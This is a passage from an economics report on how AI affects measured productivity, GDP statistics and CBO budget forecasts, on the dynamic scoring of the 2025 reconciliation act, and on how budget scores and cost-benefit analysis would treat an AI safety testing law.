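Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $10 million of services a year. Ten of the workers then spend a year rebuilding the firm's procedures around AI. Sales fall to $9 million while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the new procedures are worth the $1 million in lost sales, the firm still produced $10 million of output. But its accountants record the ten salaries as an ordinary expense, and national accountants count only the $9 million in sales.

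The next year all 100 workers serve customers again, and the new procedures raise sales to $10.5 million. Measured productivity rises by 17%, although the true gain over two years is 5%. Total factor productivity (TFP) also looks too high from then on, because part of the extra output is the return on a $1 million investment that nobody counted as capital. Economists call this dip followed by an exaggerated rise the productivity J-curve.

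Across a whole economy, the error in official output growth depends on how quickly firms' unrecorded investment in AI is growing. If that investment makes up 2% of true output and grows by 30% a year while everything else grows by 3%, true growth is about 3.5% and official growth is 3%. Once the unrecorded investment grows at the same rate as the rest of the economy, official growth is correct again, although the official level of output is still too low.

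History offers some support for the idea. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that productivity growth stayed below 1.5% for 25 years after the electric motor and the internal combustion engine were developed, then doubled in the decade from 1915. Growth was also slow for 25 years in the computer era before it sped up from 1995 to 2005. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would put American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017.

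The J-curve is hard to test because it can explain almost any productivity figure. It can attribute slow growth to firms still investing or, if growth is fast, to earlier investments raising output. To test it, a statistical office would have to measure the hidden spending directly, for example by asking firms how many paid hours their staff spend learning to use AI and redesigning work. BEA made a similar change in 1999, when it began counting software as investment.

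### What earlier tests found

That change was one of several that helped resolve the Solow paradox, which arose partly from measurement problems and partly because the gains took time to appear. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, say it took about 13 years from Solow's remark for economists to agree that computers had contributed substantially to growth. In that time BEA adopted output measures that capture shifts towards cheaper goods, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics made more use of prices adjusted for computers' speed and other features. Production of information technology also accelerated. By the early 2000s economists agreed that making and investing in information technology had accounted for over a quarter of American growth since the mid-1990s, but they found little evidence of further spillovers to the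 industries that used it.

Productivity growth then slowed, from about 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004 to about 1.3% over the following decade. Some economists again blamed mismeasurement, because smartphones, search engines and social networks had spread during those years. Two papers tested that explanation.

Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017) calculates how much output official statistics would have to be missing to explain the slowdown. If growth had been 1.5 percentage points a year faster for 11 years, output would have ended up about 18% higher, or roughly $3 trillion a year in an $18 trillion economy. Existing estimates of what internet users gained beyond what they paid were far smaller. If the missing output had instead come from the industries that make and service digital technology, their true growth would have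 had to be several times the official rate.

Syverson also found that the slowdown occurred in dozens of countries and was no larger in those that produced or used more information technology. He also compared GDP with gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up what people and companies earn from production and should in principle equal GDP. If firms were paying workers to make products that the firms then gave away, those wages would push GDI above GDP. GDI had been higher, but the gap opened before the slowdown and came from unusually high profits, not wages.

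Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, emphasised that a measurement error can explain a slowdown in productivity growth only if the error grows. Suppose computers made in America are 2% of GDP, and the official index understates their price fall by 10 points a year. Measured growth is then 0.2 points too low. Ten years later the index understates the fall by 15 points a year, but production has moved abroad and American-made computers are only 1% of GDP, so measured growth is 0.15 points too low. Correcting both periods makes the slowdown 0.05 points larger. They found this pattern in the real data. They also argued that the benefits of free apps arise mostly in people's own time, outside the market output that productivity statistics cover.

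Together, the papers show that mismeasurement is very unlikely to have caused the slowdown after 2004. Official prices may still be inaccurate, however, and an error that is now growing quickly could matter for AI. Of the possible errors anyone has quantified, the largest concerns the chips in data centres.

### Why data centres raise GDP before anyone uses them

National accountants count a data centre as output in the year a company builds it, whatever it later produces. If $600 million of a $1 billion data centre goes on imported servers, GDP rises by only $400 million, because accountants subtract the value of goods made abroad. Labour productivity may not change much, because the American builders and electricians add to hours worked as well as to output.

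If the data centre opens, it adds to GDP again by selling services to households, governments or foreign customers. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimate that these sales could soon match the investment. A rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so a fully used rack pays for itself in about a year. But Carpinelli and colleagues assume that a large share of the computing goes to final customers rather than to American firms as an input, and nobody has data on the split. When an AI company rents computing to train a new model, national accountants can record the expense as research investment, which again raises GDP before any user benefits.

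Imports have so far offset much of technology investment's boost to GDP growth. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that this investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. For the last quarter of 2025, Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve economists' figures as 0.75 points before subtracting imports and 0.14 after.

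Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) argues that this subtraction is too large. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays a Taiwanese company to make them, and usually sells them to server makers abroad. In Epoch AI's example, manufacturing a chip costs $10,000, a foreign server maker pays Nvidia $40,000 for it, and an American data centre buys it inside a server for $50,000.

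| | What the accounts should record | What they do record |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Nvidia's export | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Import of the chip in its server | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

Official statistics miss the export because customs officers record goods that cross the border, and Nvidia's chips change hands outside the country. BEA confirmed that it has no data source for such transactions. Epoch AI uses Nvidia's American profits as a stand-in for the missing value and estimates that official GDP growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points too low. Goldman Sachs economists had earlier estimated that AI had added about $160 billion to American output since 2022, of which only $45 billion appeared in GDP, according to Fortune (2025).

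Nvidia's income does appear in GDI, but statisticians cannot simply use GDI instead of GDP, because it has problems of its own, such as income that people hide from the tax authorities. International guidelines from 2025 recommend counting sales like Nvidia's as exports of the country that owns the design, but BEA took five years to adopt the previous revision. Counting them this way would raise measured American productivity, since the designers' hours are already included in total hours worked. But the increase would come from designing AI chips, so it would not show whether the people who use AI produce more.

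### The rise in productivity since 2022

American labour productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by about 2.4% a year since 2022. Erik Brynjolfsson thinks AI contributed to the increase. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* summarises the argument he made in the Financial Times early in 2026. Official statisticians had revised American job growth down by about 403,000 while output grew strongly, and he estimated productivity growth for 2025 at about 2.7%, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He thinks the economy is moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase".

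The job revision accounts for only a small part of the rise. The United States has roughly 159 million payroll jobs, so counting 403,000 fewer increases output per worker by about 0.25%. That leaves about one percentage point of the difference between 1.4% and 2.7% unexplained. The timing also fits the J-curve poorly, because the curve took about 25 years to turn upward for computers and ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Brynjolfsson acknowledges that the data are noisy and that confirming a trend takes several quarters. He also co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

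Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made the opposite case in July 2026. Labour productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output has grown at about its earlier pace since 2019, but growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 points a year, enough to account for the whole rise in productivity growth. In the boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose from a norm of 3% a year to about 5%.

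Luck attributes the slowdown in hours to labour hoarding. Suppose a firm had work for 90 people in 2021 but kept 100, expecting demand to recover. If ten later leave and the firm doesn't replace them, it produces as much as before and its productivity rises by 11%. The gain is real but happens only once, and no new technology caused it.

Growth in hours could slow because firms stop hoarding surplus workers or because a technology replaces workers, so Luck compares industries. Hours growth slowed most in the industries that had hoarded the most surplus workers through 2021. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Claude, predicted which industries had slower growth in hours or faster growth in productivity. In a regression that included both hoarding and AI exposure, only hoarding had any predictive power.

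This is the best evidence in the dispute, but the industry data end in 2024. They can rule out an AI effect large enough to move whole industries by then, as Luck says, but not one that began in 2025 with more capable tools.

Luck also cites a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts TFP for how hard firms work their staff and equipment. It rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity rose by about 2.5%. The two measures can diverge because labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, which TFP leaves out. A boom that worked mainly through investment in computers could therefore raise labour productivity without raising TFP. Luck responds that growth in capital has slowed too, unless much of the new capital is unrecorded. One year of the San Francisco series is also noisy, since economists must infer effort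 from other data, such as average working hours.

Highfill and Samuels, researchers at BEA, found some evidence on the other side. They compared industries where AI use was most common in 2022 with the rest, before and after 2021. The change in annual TFP growth was about 2 percentage points higher in the heavy users than in the other industries. This result is hard to attribute to AI. The period after 2021 covers only 2022 and 2023, and some industries counted as heavy users with only about 7% of their firms using AI. Even if those firms produced a fifth of their industry's output, their productivity would have had to grow about 10 points a year faster than other firms' to explain the result. When Highfill and Samuels defined heavy users by their AI use in 2018 instead, the effect fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

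Soto and colleagues found that productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but those industries were already ahead before generative AI arrived. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects changes that began earlier.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, seem to disagree, since they find that AI is already materially affecting official productivity figures. Much of the difference is in what they measure. They find that software and software research contributed half of the average 2% growth in productivity between 2017 and 2024. That total includes every kind of software, and most of the period came before ChatGPT, so one would expect these figures to show a pickup that began before generative AI.

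Current levels of AI use also imply a small effect. If the 13% of American workers who used AI daily in late 2025 each produced 5% more because of it, national output would be about 0.65% higher, or roughly 0.2 points a year over three years. That is less than the effect of the single revision to the 2025 job figures. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports from a survey of American executives that adoption is wide but shallow, and that measured gains lag behind the ones executives perceive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*, reports that in March 2026 Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two uses.

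The evidence through 2024 favours Luck and the Federal Reserve staff over Brynjolfsson, and correcting for mismeasurement changes that conclusion little. Better price measures for household AI would add perhaps 0.1 percentage points to growth, and counting Nvidia's exports would add about 0.3, mostly in the past year. The effect of hidden investment could be larger, but nobody has measured it for AI.

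Industry figures for 2025 and 2026 will be a better test. If firms were only shedding surplus staff, productivity growth should fall back towards 1.3% once they have finished, regardless of which industries use AI most. If AI is responsible, the industries that use it most should pull further ahead of their own past trend, and growth should last after hiring recovers. Budget forecasters have to make their estimates before those figures are complete, and CBO added an AI gain to its baseline in February 2026.

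## AI in budget forecasts and dynamic scores

CBO's February 2026 forecast, which runs to 2036, includes a gain from AI for the first time. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more organisations adopt generative AI, partly offsetting the drag from an ageing population. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026) puts the gain at 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Bove (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* that CBO expects output in 2036 to be 1% higher than it would have been without AI.

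### From 0.1 points a year to 1% of GDP

The match between the two figures is partly a coincidence. Ten years of 0.1% growth compound to 1.001^10, or 1.01, but Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, note that CBO's 0.1 points apply to total factor productivity (TFP) in nonfarm businesses, which make up about 75% of the economy. The direct gain for the whole economy is therefore 0.075 points a year, or 0.75% after ten years.

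The rest of the GDP gain comes from investment, because firms buy more equipment when TFP rises. Dynan and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.5 points of TFP growth in nonfarm businesses would directly add 0.38 points a year to GDP growth, or 3.8% over a decade. Once investment had responded, GDP would be about 5% higher. CBO expects AI to add a fifth as much to TFP growth, which by the same proportion would raise GDP by about 1%.

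CBO (2026) projects federal debt of $56.2 trillion in 2036, or 120.2% of GDP. This implies GDP of $46.7 trillion, of which about $460 billion in 2036 prices, or roughly 1%, is due to AI. In today's economy of roughly $32 trillion, 1% is $320 billion. The gain grows by about 0.1% of GDP a year, so it adds a total of about $2.3 trillion of output from 2027 to 2036.

CBO's summary of the forecast attributes the gain to wider adoption but includes no calculation. The gain is very close to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year for the whole economy. The formula he used gives a gain of 0.75% over ten years if AI is worth using for about 24% of the tasks it could speed up; he assumed 23%. CBO may have reached its number another way. One good reason for a low number is that AI may partly replace other sources of growth. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Jones showing that output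 per person has grown at a fairly stable rate for 150 years, even as electricity, computers and other major technologies arrived.

Dynan and colleagues still used 0.1 points as CBO's current assumption in July 2026, and noted that CBO had not published a figure for the years after the first decade. CBO revised its budget estimates over the summer for other reasons. *12-Month Rolling Deficit is $1.9 Trillion in July 2026* (2026), from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for smaller deficits, reports that CBO raised its estimate of the 2026 deficit from $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion, mainly because the Supreme Court had struck down many of the administration's tariffs.

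### Too low or too high

Most of the forecasts in the earlier comparison are higher than CBO's, some more than ten times as high. AEI reports that the Trump administration expects overall economic growth of 3.0% a year, against CBO's 1.8%. At those rates, the administration's projected economy would be 12% larger than CBO's after ten years, a difference about 12 times the size of the gain CBO expects from AI.

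Douglas Elmendorf, who directed CBO from 2009 to 2015, studied with Dynan and Sheiner how the budget would change if AI added 0.5 or 1 percentage point a year to TFP growth in nonfarm businesses, on top of what CBO already assumes. CBO's forecast already includes 0.1 points from AI, so the total gains would be six and eleven times as large as CBO's. They present these scenarios as illustrations, not predictions, and do not assign them probabilities, so the paper does not show that CBO's figure is wrong. They acknowledge that AI might have only a small effect, for example if public resistance slows its spread, and they favour policies that would work under a range of outcomes.

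CSIS warns that official forecasts may be too optimistic. Using CBO's published sensitivity analysis, it calculates that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. It also estimates the extra borrowing if the recent rise in productivity proves temporary. The government would borrow about $1.1 trillion more than forecast if half of the fall in hours growth behind that rise reverses, and about $2.2 trillion more if all of it does.

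At $300 billion for each 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth, an error of $2.2 trillion corresponds to about 0.7 points, or seven times what CBO attributes to AI. If AI added nothing to productivity growth, the loss would be closer to $300 billion. The $2.2 trillion warning concerns the whole increase in productivity growth since 2022, and it applies only to the extent that CBO expects that increase to last.

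The $300 billion is also only 1.2% of the $24.4 trillion in total deficits that CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) projects for 2027 to 2036. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives a two-thirds chance that GDP growth, before adjusting for inflation, will average between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range is 24 times as wide as the AI gain, so the choice between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points makes little difference to the forecast as a whole.

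### Why growth does not pay off the debt

Suppose an economy produces $100, and its government collects $18 in revenue and spends $24. The deficit is $6, or 6% of GDP. AI then makes the economy 10% larger, and revenue rises by the same percentage, to $19.80. If spending stays at $24, the deficit falls to $4.20, or 3.8% of GDP. If spending also rises by 10%, to $26.40, the deficit is $6.60, which is still 6% of GDP. The deficit therefore falls as a share of GDP only if spending grows more slowly than the economy.

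Dynan and colleagues find the same thing in their detailed estimates. CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. An extra 0.5 points of TFP growth a year would make GDP 16% larger than projected in 2056 and debt 39 points of GDP lower, offsetting about half of the projected rise. Of those 39 points, 30 come from spending growing more slowly than GDP and only two from revenue growing faster than GDP. The other seven come from existing debt being a smaller share of a larger GDP, after subtracting the cost of higher interest rates on that debt.

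Spending lags partly because of the rules for Social Security, the federal pension. If AI raises wages by 5%, a worker who retires afterwards gets a pension about 5% higher, but someone who has already retired gets only the usual increase for inflation. CBO also assumes that spending Congress sets each year, such as defence and research, will rise only with inflation over the first ten years. Dynan and colleagues estimate that this spending will fall from 6.1% of GDP in 2025 to 4.5% in 2056.

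They doubt that Congress would allow this. Defence spending has shown no trend relative to GDP for three decades, and spending on most smaller programmes has shown none for six. If voters want schools, roads and pensions to keep up with private incomes, much of the 30 points would disappear. Interest rates could also raise or lower the estimate. CBO expects rates to rise by about as much as TFP growth does, because faster growth raises the return on investment. If rates did not rise, debt would be a further 12 points of GDP lower after 30 years.

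The effect on the debt also depends on who gets the extra income. If all of it went to the richest fifth of households, the debt would fall by 49 percentage points of GDP instead of 39, because those households pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal taxes, compared with 20.6% for all households.

Iselin and Nunn (2026) are less hopeful about revenue because they expect more of the gain to go to owners of capital rather than workers. In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, a study for the Yale Budget Lab research centre, they estimate that rapid growth from AI would raise federal revenue in 2030 by up to $216 billion. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) gives the growth rate in that scenario as 3.3% a year and compares the revenue with a projected deficit of $2.2 trillion. If GDP grew by 3.3% a year from 2027 instead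 of CBO's 1.8%, it would be about 6% higher in 2030. At the average ratio of federal revenue to GDP, that would bring in roughly $390 billion, almost twice the Yale figure.

Axios explains the shortfall by comparing tax rates. The top rate is 37% on salaries, 21% on company profits and 23.8% on long-term investment gains. These rates overstate the contrast, because the same profit can be taxed twice. A company that earns an extra $100 pays $21, and if a shareholder at the top rate receives the other $79, the Treasury collects another $18.80. The total is $39.80, slightly more than the $37 it would collect from $100 of top-rate salary. The Treasury collects less when the shareholder is a retirement account or a university endowment, which Axios says hold much of the country's capital, or when investors keep shares that have risen in value instead of selling them.

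Spending on people who lose their jobs could use up more of the gain. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that in the Yale Budget Lab's best case, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, the debt would level off as a share of the economy. Fortune (2026) reports that it would not stabilise in either of two versions that include support for displaced workers. One provides $5,500 a person, the amount the government now spends on an unemployed worker, and the other $42,400, the amount it spends on a retiree. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale centre, told Fortune that AI was unlikely to be "some kind of free, infinite money tree". Dynan and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI puts about 3 million people out of work at any one time. Supporting that many people would cost $16.5 billion a year at the lower amount and $127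 billion at the higher one, which is more than half of the $216 billion in extra revenue.

Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026) estimates that faster growth from AI could cut the deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%. It also estimates that five side effects could reverse more than half of that reduction, leaving the deficit above 4% of GDP.

### How CBO scores a law that changes the economy

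Dynamic scoring applies the same reasoning about growth to a single bill rather than to the baseline. The best-documented recent case is the 2025 reconciliation act, which its supporters call the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It extended the 2017 tax cuts, added new ones, and cut spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

CBO began with a conventional estimate, which holds the size of the economy fixed. The Washington Examiner's *CBO says 'big, beautiful bill' will add $3.4 trillion to deficits* (2025) reports this estimate for the final law. CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* uses CBO's February 2026 figures to set out the later steps.

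| Effect on deficits, 2025 to 2034 | Trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Lost revenue | +4.5 |
| Lower spending | −1.1 |
| Conventional estimate | 3.4 |
| Interest on the extra borrowing | +0.7 |
| Gain from a larger economy | −0.28 |
| Higher interest rates | +0.41 |
| Dynamic score | 4.2 |

The law makes the economy larger, but it also makes all federal borrowing more expensive, and the second effect is $125 billion larger over the decade. A CBO working paper (2026) describes how the agency calculated the economic effects.

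For the first years, CBO mainly estimates how much the law adds to spending by households, businesses and governments. It assumes that some households cannot borrow or save and so spend any extra income at once, while the others spend 2 cents of each extra dollar per year. It places 95% of households in the poorest tenth and 8% in the richest tenth in the first group. A one-off payment of $100 therefore raises a household's spending by about $95 on average in the poorest tenth and about $10 in the richest.

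CBO then multiplies the new spending by a demand multiplier, the total change in output for each extra dollar of spending:

Change in output = change in spending × demand multiplier

The multiplier is 1.15 over the first year, because a shop that sells more hires staff, who spend their wages. Over two years it falls to 0.50, because the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to hold down inflation, which pushes output in the second year below where it would have been. The $95 of new spending therefore adds $109 to output after one year but only $48 after two. CBO also publishes low and high estimates of the two-year multiplier, 0.17 and 0.83, so the high estimate is almost five times the low one.

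In later years, demand matters little and CBO uses a growth model. Output depends on TFP (A), the capital stock (K) and hours worked (H):

Output = A × K^0.4 × H^0.6

A 1% rise in hours therefore adds about 0.6% to output, a 1% rise in capital adds 0.4%, and a 1% rise in TFP adds 1%. CRFB reports that CBO expects the law to raise hours by an average of 0.4%, which adds 0.24% to output. If the capital stock were also 1% larger and TFP 0.06% higher, output would rise by 0.7% in total, which is CBO's estimate of the law's average effect on GDP.

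Each of these inputs combines many effects. Lower tax rates make an extra hour of work more rewarding, and stricter conditions on food aid and Medicaid push some people to take jobs. The law's spending on immigration enforcement removes other workers. Businesses invest more because they can deduct the full price of new equipment immediately. CBO expects better air traffic control and more research to raise productivity, and lower college enrolment to reduce it. It estimates that each extra dollar of public infrastructure raises output by 12.4 cents a year, or 9.2 cents after wear and tear.

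CBO shifts gradually from its short-term model to its growth model. The short-term model supplies the whole estimate for 2025 and 2026. Its weight falls to 75% in 2027, 50% in 2028 and 25% in 2029, with the growth model supplying the rest, and from 2030 CBO uses only the growth model. If the short-term model put GDP 1.2% higher in 2028 and the growth model put it 0.4% higher, CBO would estimate 0.8%. CBO estimates that the law will make GDP 0.9% higher in 2026, 0.5% higher in 2029 and 0.7% higher in the last years of the decade. The gain dips because the boost to demand fades before the extra work and investment have fully built up.

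The last step concerns interest rates, which rise when the government borrows more because it competes with companies for savings. CBO estimates that each extra percentage point of debt relative to GDP raises the interest rate on ten-year government bonds by almost 0.02 percentage points in the long run. The law adds roughly ten points of GDP to the debt by the mid-2030s, so the rate should eventually be almost 0.2 points higher, and CBO expects it to be 0.14 points higher by 2034. On a debt of about $50 trillion, an increase of 0.14 points comes to $70 billion a year once the government has refinanced all of its bonds.

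Higher rates also discourage companies from investing, which economists call crowding out. CBO estimates that a one-point rise in the ten-year rate cuts private investment by 4.6% a year, so a rise of 0.14 points cuts it by about 0.6%. Less investment means a smaller economy, which changes the debt ratio and therefore interest rates again. CBO repeats the calculation until the changes become negligible.

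### Six forecasts of the same law

CRFB compares CBO's dynamic score with five others. The last column shows how much each forecaster's predicted economic effects add to or subtract from the law's cost over ten years.

| Forecaster | Effect on GDP | Effect on deficits |
|---|---|---|
| CBO | 0.7% higher on average | +$125 billion |
| Tax Policy Center | 0.5% higher | +$100 billion |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Not given | +$420 billion before interest |
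| Yale Budget Lab | 0.2% lower | +$1.6 trillion |
| Tax Foundation | 0.7% higher in the long run | −$1 trillion |
| White House economists | Not given | −$2.1 trillion |

CBO and the Tax Foundation almost agree about growth, but their estimates of the effect on the deficit differ by more than $1.1 trillion. The Tax Foundation leaves out the effect of extra debt on interest rates and growth, which explains at least $405 billion of the gap, the amount CBO adds for higher rates. The rest comes from the Tax Foundation's much larger estimate of the revenue that growth would bring in. However, the two scores do not cover quite the same law, because the Tax Foundation modelled only the main tax provisions.

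The White House's Council of Economic Advisers says that growth would pay for more than half of what it considers the law's cost. If the Treasury collects about 18 cents of each extra dollar of GDP, recovering $2.1 trillion would take about $12 trillion of extra output over the decade. GDP would have to be about 3% higher on average, more than four times CBO's estimate. That gap supports CRFB's view that the council's estimate is far outside the mainstream. NTD's *White House Projects Economic Growth With One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026) reports that the council raised its expectations again in April 2026.

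### The standing quarrels

Opponents of dynamic scoring cite this spread of results as a reason not to rely on it. They argue that if respected models disagree by trillions of dollars, whoever chooses the model can determine the result. Supporters reply that leaving out the economy amounts to estimating that the law has no effect on growth, which nobody believes about a $3.4 trillion law. Both arguments have merit. CBO publishes the conventional estimate and the dynamic score separately, so readers can see how much depends on the economic model, which was about 3% of the total for this law.

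Critics also complain that they can't check CBO's work. In response, CBO has put the code for its model of taxes on investment online and promised more modelling tools, source code and technical notes (CBO 2026). The working paper describes the basis for one input, the split of extra hours between new workers and longer hours, as particularly uncertain. Even when the equations are published, their inputs may be wrong. CBO based its starting assumption that people who lose Medicaid work 2% more on its own reading of a handful of studies, which another analyst could read differently.

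The ten-year window had a larger effect than the economic model on the score of this law. CRFB notes that the official window started with fiscal year 2025, before most of the law's tax cuts began, and that only three months of that year remained when the law passed. Moving the window to 2026–2035 raises the dynamic score from $4.2 trillion to $4.7 trillion. Some of the law's tax breaks, such as those on tips and overtime pay, also expire after 2028. CRFB estimates that the law would cost nearly $6.5 trillion through 2035 if Congress extended its temporary measures, before any economic effects. A tax break that costs $100 billion a year scores at $300 billion if it expires after three years and $1 trillion if it lasts for ten, so lawmakers have a reason to set an expiry date that they don't intend to keep.

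The choice of baseline can change the total even more. CBO measured the law against current law, under which the 2017 tax cuts would have expired. The Washington Examiner's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act will add $4.7 trillion to deficits* explains that Republicans instead used a "current policy" baseline, which assumes the cuts continue, so extending them is scored as costing nothing. Defenders of that method say taxpayers would see no change in their bills. But if Congress passes a temporary tax cut and later uses this baseline to make it permanent, no score ever includes the cost of the extension.

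Both parties quote from the same estimates. Axios' *Trump's budget bill gets a new, bigger price tag* (2025) describes an example from June 2025, when the dynamic score of the House's version of Trump's budget bill raised its estimated cost from $2.4 trillion to $2.8 trillion. Republicans could point to the projected 0.5% increase in GDP, and Democrats to the larger deficit. According to the estimate reproduced by Claremont McKenna College, growth would reduce deficits by $85 billion before interest, and higher interest rates would add $441 billion.

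Lawmakers also compare later results with CBO's forecasts. The House Budget Committee's *New CBO Report Highlights Revenue Gains from One Big Beautiful Bill* (2026) quotes its chairman, Jodey Arrington, who said in August that CBO had raised its estimate of revenue other than tariffs by $50 billion and credited the law. The law's tax cuts cost about $450 billion a year on average, so even if growth caused by the law accounted for all $50 billion, it would offset about a ninth of the lost revenue. A single year's revenue also depends on share prices, inflation and other factors, so it can't show which model was right.

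### Scoring an AI safety law

Suppose Congress requires developers to test powerful AI systems and wait for the results before releasing them, and the law permanently removes a tenth of the AI gain in CBO's baseline. Annual productivity growth would be 0.01 percentage points lower. Since a 0.1-point reduction would add about $300 billion to deficits over ten years, this one would add about $30 billion.

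People would lose far more than the $30 billion budget figure. Output would be about 0.1%, or $46 billion, lower in 2036 and about $230 billion lower over the decade. The budget figure is smaller because the Treasury receives only a share of what people earn, and because slower growth also holds down some spending and interest rates.

The score would reflect even less of the harm that the law prevents. Suppose testing stops faulty AI systems from killing 200 people a year, all of working age, who each pay $12,000 a year in federal taxes. Saving 2,000 lives over ten years is a benefit of $28.2 billion at the HHS value of a statistical life (VSL), $14.1 million. The Treasury would collect tax from 200 extra people in the first year and 2,000 in the tenth, about $132 million in all. If the people saved were retired, the law would increase spending on pensions and health care, and saving them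 would worsen its score.

| Over ten years | Effect on people | Effect on the deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | $230 billion less output | $30 billion higher |
| 2,000 deaths prevented | $28.2 billion of benefit | $0.13 billion lower |

Some prevented harms would affect the budget more. If the law stopped cyberattacks that would otherwise shut down factories and cost $5 billion of output a year, the Treasury would collect about $9 billion more over the decade. CBO could credit the law with that money only if its baseline allowed for the attacks. CBO (2026) aims to put its economic projections in the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Such a forecast can include small, regular losses but not a disaster that will probably never happen, so a law that prevents such a disaster gets no credit.

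The $30 billion estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the law permanently removes a tenth of the gain, which is invented for this example and would need evidence. If the law instead delayed the benefits of AI once, by three months, output would be about 0.025% lower each year and the deficit would rise by about $13 billion. If testing made hospitals and banks more willing to use AI, growth could speed up and the score could show a saving. The estimate also depends on how much AI is assumed to add to growth. If AI added 0.6 points a year instead of 0.1, as in the mildest of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios, removing a tenth of the gain would cost about $180 billion. The same law would look six times as expensive, and its score would still include almost nothing for safety, even if more capable AI also did more damage.

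CBO would probably never publish the $30 billion figure. The House rule requires dynamic estimates for major legislation, which normally means a bill whose direct effects reach 0.25% of GDP in some year, or about $80 billion. A testing law would fall far below that, so it would get a conventional estimate unless the chair of the budget committee designated it as major. The conventional estimate would list the cost of the testing agency, perhaps $50 million a year, and developers' compliance costs. A figure like $30 billion would more likely come from a lobbyist or a member of Congress who multiplied CBO's rule of thumb by a guess.

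Quoting that figure as the price of the safety law would misuse the score, which measures only a law's effect on the deficit. Nobody would judge a law against drunk driving by its effect on tax receipts. A critic could reply that members of Congress treat scores as prices, whatever CBO intends, and that an agency that knows this bears some responsibility for how members read them.

A dynamic score gets a safety law's effect on the deficit wrong if it subtracts the growth the law prevents but leaves out the GDP losses the law avoids by preventing fraud, outages and accidents. CBO can add a new economic effect to its analysis when a law calls for one. For the 2025 act, it built a method to estimate how much auctions of radio frequencies would add to output, based on what companies would bid for them. It could do something similar for economic losses from AI, starting with those that insurers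 and banks already record. Until it has an estimate of those losses, a conventional estimate, which leaves out both the lost growth and the avoided losses, would mislead Congress less than a dynamic score that includes only the lost growth.

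## Cost-benefit analysis of AI safety rules

A cost-benefit analysis, unlike a budget score, is supposed to cover all of a safety rule's effects on people, including the loss when the rule delays a useful AI product. Most assessments of AI rules so far estimate the paperwork burden in detail but put no money value on the harm the rule would prevent.

### What a federal agency has to do

The main requirement for cost-benefit analysis is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. It requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules and to issue them only if they conclude that the benefits justify the costs. "Economically significant" rules need the fullest analysis. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews rules for the White House budget office, defines these mainly as rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100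 million or more. Benefits count toward the threshold, so a rule that costs $10 million a year and prevents $150 million of fraud qualifies. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million by executive order in 2023, but President Trump revoked that order, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* explains.

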